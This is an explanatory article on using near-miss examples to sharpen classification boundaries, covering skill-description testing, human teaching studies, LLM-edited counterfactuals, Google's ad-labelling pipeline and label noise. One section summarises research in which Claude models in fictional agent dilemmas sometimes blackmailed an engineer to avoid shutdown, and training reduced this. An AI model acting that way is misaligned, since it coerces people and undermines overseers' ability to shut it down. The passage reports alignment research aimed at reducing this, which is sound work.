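Near misses can also make a boundary clearer without any training. An agent that uses skills first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and loads the full instructions if the description seems to match the request. The description therefore determines when the agent uses the skill, and a developer can move that boundary by editing a few sentences.

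The Agent Skills guide recommends testing a skill's description on about 20 realistic requests, half of which should load the skill. It gives two strong negative examples for the CSV-analysis skill. One user wants to update formulas in an Excel budget, which requires editing a spreadsheet rather than analyzing it. Another wants a Python script that uploads each row of a CSV file to a database, which requires no analysis.

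The procedure has five steps:

1. Put about 60% of the requests in a training set and 40% in a validation set, with a similar mix of positives and negatives in each.
2. Run every request three times, because an agent may load the skill on one run and not on the next. A positive passes if the skill loads in at least half the runs, and a negative passes if it loads in fewer than half.
3. Revise the description using only the failures in the training set. If the skill loads too often, state what it does not do. If it loads too rarely, broaden the description.
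4. Repeat, usually no more than five times.
5. Keep the version that does best on the validation set, which may not be the last one.

Developers should identify the general kind of request that failed and describe it, rather than copy keywords from the failed requests into the description. A description with copied keywords would fit the test requests but not new ones, like a model that has memorized its exceptions.

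Such a small test can catch only large errors. The validation set has about eight requests, four of them negatives. A description that wrongly loads the skill for one near miss in five would pass all four about 41% of the time. Each request is also run only three times, so a near miss that loads the skill 30% of the time would pass as a negative in 78% of tests.

The guide's example shows how hard it can be to label requests. It replaces the description "Process CSV files" with a longer one that covers users who have a CSV, TSV or Excel file and want to "explore, transform, or visualize the data". An agent could reasonably apply that to the user with the Excel budget, whose request was supposed to be a negative. In a positive example elsewhere in the guide, the user asks for a new profit-margin column in an Excel file, which is also a kind of editing. Somebody has to decide which of these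 requests fall inside the boundary before near misses can correct the description.

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that automates this process by testing a description on sample prompts and suggesting edits. Anthropic ran it on its document-creation skills and reports better triggering on five of six public ones. The article doesn't report the error rates, the number of prompts, or how much of the improvement came from near misses.

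### Do these boundaries hold in new situations?

Most of these tests resemble the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined situations that resemble it less. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in three such scenarios, then trained it on different data.

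| Added training data | Size | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first dataset had about 10,000 examples very close to the test, all with the right decision, yet training on it removed less than a third of the bad behaviour. To improve the responses, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude instructions about ethics when it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The decisions stayed the same, but the responses now included reasons for them.

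The advice dataset looked much less like the test, because the user rather than Claude faced the dilemma and the conversations involved no actions or tools. Training on it matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, where training on dilemmas like the test brought no clear improvement. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the two models about equally safe.

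In the last step of preparing this advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When trained without this step, the model took the unethical option 19% of the time, almost as often as with no added training. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than how closely the situations resembled the test, which is consistent with Kim and Kim's result for refusals.

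In the dilemmas Kutasov and colleagues used for training, the assistant always declined, and none was paired with a similar situation in which it should go ahead. The experiment is therefore evidence that close examples can teach too narrow a lesson, but it doesn't show whether matched examples of both kinds would have generalized better.

Varied contexts did help. Much of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to those chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful.

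## Where do good near misses come from, and what do they cost?

Near misses come mainly from teachers who invent them, editors who alter existing examples, language models that write them, and programs that search unlabelled data for similar examples that should have different labels. These sources differ in cost, how often the labels are right, and how varied the examples are.

### Teachers who can write any example

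People often produce near misses without being told to. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) studied 39 online workers who taught four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "starts with [ and ends with ]". For each rule, the workers wrote between 1 and 13 positive and negative examples. Many of the negatives were lightly edited positives. The workers usually grouped similar strings together, and 102 of these groups began with a positive and 28 with a negative.

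One set of examples for the bracket rule paired `[dog]` with `dog`, `[cat]` with `cat` and `[123]` with `123`. Each negative closely copies its positive but drops both brackets, so a learner could still conclude that only the opening bracket matters, or only the closing one. Another set included the negatives `[skfhme5` and `ksuen]`, which rule out both of those conclusions. These negatives weren't close copies of any positive in their set, but they were more informative because each broke only one requirement.

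Ouyang and Frank also wrote a program that assumed its examples came from a helpful teacher. In the best cases, it gave the right rule a probability of about 80%, compared with 25% for a program that treated the examples as random. Both programs had only three rules to choose from. The workers had mislabelled 6.6% of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more harm to a learner that assumes its teacher is helpful.

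### Teachers who can only choose

In an earlier experiment, people teaching a robot avoided the boundary at first. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants arranged photographs of objects from least to most graspable and labelled each one. They then showed the robot only as many as they thought necessary, about eight on average.

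According to the theory of teaching dimension, a teacher should show the two objects on either side of the boundary, but nobody started with those. Twenty people started with the object they considered most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Some people (14) alternated between clear positives and clear negatives and gradually moved toward the boundary, while 14 worked from one end to the other and three showed only positives.

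Khan and colleagues attribute this to the learner not knowing which feature matters. In their model, every object has many features, but the correct rule is a threshold on one of them. The learner picks at random from the single-feature thresholds that fit the examples so far. If the first two objects are right at the boundary, they hardly differ on the relevant feature, so almost all the thresholds that separate them use irrelevant ones. The learner will then be wrong about half the time. With ten features, starting from opposite extremes reduces the error to about 44%. Later examples eliminate more of the irrelevant features, so the teacher can choose examples closer to the boundary.

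If the relevant feature runs from 0 to 1 and the boundary is at 0.5, the best first positive is at

**a = ( √(c² + 2c) − c + 1 ) / 2**

and the best first negative is at 1 − a. Here c is the total difference between the two objects on all the irrelevant features. With ten features, c averages 3, which puts the examples at 0.94 and 0.06. If c is zero, both belong at the boundary.

This formula may explain why the two groups of teachers behaved differently. Ouyang and Frank's teachers could change part of a string and leave the rest as it was, which makes c close to zero. Khan and colleagues' teachers had to choose from photographs of objects that differed in many ways. A contrast pair can therefore come early, but borderline examples that differ in many other respects should come after clear ones.

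Singla and colleagues found support for starting with clear cases in an experiment that taught online workers to classify pictures of insects and birds. Their algorithm allowed for learners who make mistakes and began with easy pictures. Workers it taught did better than those taught by a method that was designed for learners who make no mistakes and began with difficult pictures. These findings about order matter less for neural networks, because developers usually shuffle the training data.

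### Paying people to edit

Before language models could edit text reliably, developers had to decide whether to pay people to edit existing examples or to write new ones. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) compared the two approaches for yes/no questions about a passage. Workers added or removed up to four words to flip a question's answer. Each edited question cost about $0.20, compared with an estimated $0.60 for a new one.

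At those prices, $900 buys either 1,500 new questions or 750 new questions plus three edited versions of each, 3,000 in all. Khashabi and colleagues estimated that a model trained on the second set would do about 10% better on Gardner and colleagues' contrast set and about 5% better on questions from another dataset. Editing was worthwhile as long as an edit cost no more than about 60% of the price of a new question. When the two cost the same, edited questions were about as useful as new ones on two of the three tests.

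Much of the advantage therefore came from getting more examples for the same money. Language models can now write both kinds very cheaply, so that advantage has probably shrunk, and checking accounts for a larger share of the cost.

### How often do language models' edits change the label?

In *Truth or Twist?*, 90 people judged edits by five open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model and prompting method, 42% to 73% of edits changed the true label for the sentiment of film reviews, and 62% to 87% did for news topics. For inference between sentences, every edit they checked changed the label. Each rate is based on only 45 edits.

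Automatic judges were a poor substitute for people. Even the best differed from human judgments by an average of 23 percentage points. The judges usually accepted too many sentiment edits and too few inference edits. For example, people found that 62% of one model's sentiment edits had changed the label, but the automatic judges accepted 84% to 88%. If the 45 edits were typical, a developer who relied on those judges would mislabel at least a quarter of the accepted edits.

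Giving the editing model feedback and letting it try again can help. The table shows how often the edits in *iFlip* changed a BERT classifier's prediction, across three language models and several variants of each method.

| Task | Earlier methods | Repeated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 59–92% | 96–100% |
| News topic | 16–64% | 73–98% |
| Inference, edited premise | 17–48% | 44–66% |
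| Inference, edited hypothesis | 25–53% | 54–83% |

These figures count changes in the classifier's answer, not in the correct label. For inference, the classifier probably misses many real changes, since BERT also recognized far fewer than people did in *Truth or Twist?*. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* also used a classifier and reports similar rates for English, at 43% to 51% for inference and 87% to 92% for topics. Across languages, the model's most common fault was copying the original text without making the necessary change. If a developer gives such a copy the opposite label, the training data contain a direct contradiction.

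A near miss also has to be close to the original, and models often fail to meet both requirements. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models that made predictions from a few facts, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The models then had to edit the facts to change their own prediction. Without further instructions, they succeeded 97% of the time on the income task but usually changed far more than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, they succeeded only 36% of the time.

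In a similar task, OpenAI's o3 had to edit a house's details to raise its own price prediction above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it overshot by choosing the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. That example is on the right side of the boundary but gives little information about where the boundary is. Mayne and colleagues tested models on their own boundaries, so a model might do better at editing towards a rule that a person has stated clearly.

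Splitting the work into stages also seems to help. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini introduced faults into scientific papers through a series of smaller tasks, each with an explanation. This produced much better edits than a single prompt, and people judged 88% of the edits to the papers' research logic correct.

### Negatives that all sound alike

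Even correctly labelled negatives can be too similar to one another. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three hard negatives for each of 2,000 search questions, then grouped all the texts by their embeddings. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained no questions, positives or negatives from the search collection. These negatives tended to be generic or off topic, and many followed a template.

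A search model can learn to recognize this style instead of judging relevance. During training, the share of the contrastive loss that came from generated negatives fell more than a thousandfold, while negatives from the collection remained difficult. The generated negatives still changed the model's weights, but increasingly in directions that had little to do with relevance. The table shows search quality (nDCG@10) on four benchmarks.

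| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the collection only | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Collection plus simple generated negatives | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

For their own method, Zhang and colleagues had the language model work out why the positive passage answered the question, then write versions that each broke a particular requirement. For the question about kilohertz in a megahertz, such a negative might explain how many kilohertz are in a gigahertz. They also changed the training objective to make generated negatives harder to recognize by their source, so the last row shows the combined effect of the new negatives and the new objective.

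Edits are also limited by the examples they start from. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compared edited medical images with images generated from scratch. When only 1% of the data had labels, the edited images were less varied, and training on the generated ones gave better results. Edited text often helps most when data are scarce, but a few originals may not cover enough of the boundary.

### Google's search for confusing pairs

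Near misses may already exist in unlabelled data. In Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google describes how it finds them among advertisements that may break its policies. For a policy against clickbait, the procedure works like this:

1. A language model receives a description of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or harmless.
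2. A program groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same for the ads labelled harmless. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the model may be confused.
3. Within each overlap, the program finds the most similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on some of the expert labels and use the rest to test it.
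5. They repeat the process with the new model until it agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or stops improving.

The pairs in step 3 are only candidates because the model's labels may be wrong. If the experts decide that both ads in a pair are harmless, the ads don't form a contrast pair, but the experts' labels still correct the model's mistake.

Krause and Chang compared this procedure with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The new training sets had about 450 examples for the easier of two tasks and 250 for the harder one. The table shows how well each model agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa suits this task because a model that called every ad harmless would be right about almost all of them but have a kappa of zero.

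| Task | Model size | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's agreement with the experts rose by 55% to 65%, with 1/220 to 1/400 as many training examples. The smaller model's agreement was low and about the same with either training set. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production.

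Theory predicts that choosing which examples to label greatly reduces the number needed, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from near misses. The selected examples also had better labels, since crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the selected examples were positives, compared with 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. To isolate the effect of selection, Google would have to compare these examples with an equally balanced set of ordinary ads labelled by the same experts.

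The test also favours the selected examples because its ads were chosen the same way. It therefore measures performance on confusing ads rather than typical ones.

The procedure can save money even though experts cost more than crowd workers. Two experts rated each example, so 450 training examples took about 900 judgements. If those judgements were the only cost, the smaller set would be cheaper than the larger crowd-labelled one as long as each judgement cost less than about 110 times as much as a crowd label.

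*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes another search at Google, this one for ads that are offensive only in response to a particular query. One example is an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. The program starts from ads that people have labelled offensive and spreads the label to ads with similar images and landing pages. It then uses these ads to find borderline pairs of queries and ads. The complete system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairs than an older classifier, but it also used a much stronger model to label training data.

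### Why labels are least reliable near the boundary

Kumar and colleagues report that people disagreed about borderline ads and that the resulting errors limited their older classifier. More complex versions often just became more confident in wrong answers. Language models are also less consistent near a boundary. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable except in a narrow region around its boundary.

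An invented example shows why. Suppose every ad has a true score from 0 to 100 for how misleading it is, and the policy blocks ads that score above 60. Labellers estimate the score with a typical error of 5 points (one standard deviation). The table shows how often they would wrongly allow an ad if their errors are independent.

| True score | One labeller | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
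|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 42% | 38% | 31% |
| 65 | 16% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 75 | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |

Suppose a learner puts the line halfway between the highest-scoring allowed ad and the lowest-scoring blocked one. If those ads score 59 and 61, it puts the line at 60, which is correct. But if a labeller mistakenly labels the ad at 61 as allowed and the next blocked ad is at 75, the line moves to 68, and the learner will accept misleading ads that score between 60 and 68.

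This mistake is hard to detect because it doesn't contradict any other label. If a labeller allowed an ad at 95, the blocked ad at 75 would reveal the error. So the labels that most need checking are those on the most informative examples.

Majority voting is the usual remedy, but as the table shows, it helps least with the closest cases. Khashabi and colleagues went further and discarded questions on which workers did not agree. They first showed workers all the versions of a question together, then checked each version separately. Discarding questions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can remove the closest near misses and leave a gap in the examples around the boundary.

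Kumar and colleagues regularly tested their labellers on clear examples, kept labels only from those who did well, and had experts review likely mistakes. The tests catch careless labellers, but a careful one could pass them and still judge borderline cases differently. Choi and colleagues had two people label each search result independently, without seeing the model's answer, and discuss any disagreement.

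Developers can use a model to decide which labels to check. *FINER* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote descriptions of images that were meant to be false, but some were true. The researchers looked for cases where another model confidently disagreed with the label, since these labels were the most likely to be wrong. They adjusted the confidence threshold until a person found no wrong labels among ten examples near it. Such a small sample can miss problems, because even if 10% of the labels were wrong, ten correct ones in a row would still occur about 35% of the time.

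None of these checks can settle a case that the rule leaves ambiguous. In the study of faulty research papers, annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because an added word such as "significant" may or may not be a statistical claim. More votes would only show which reading is more common, so the labelling instructions have to specify one.
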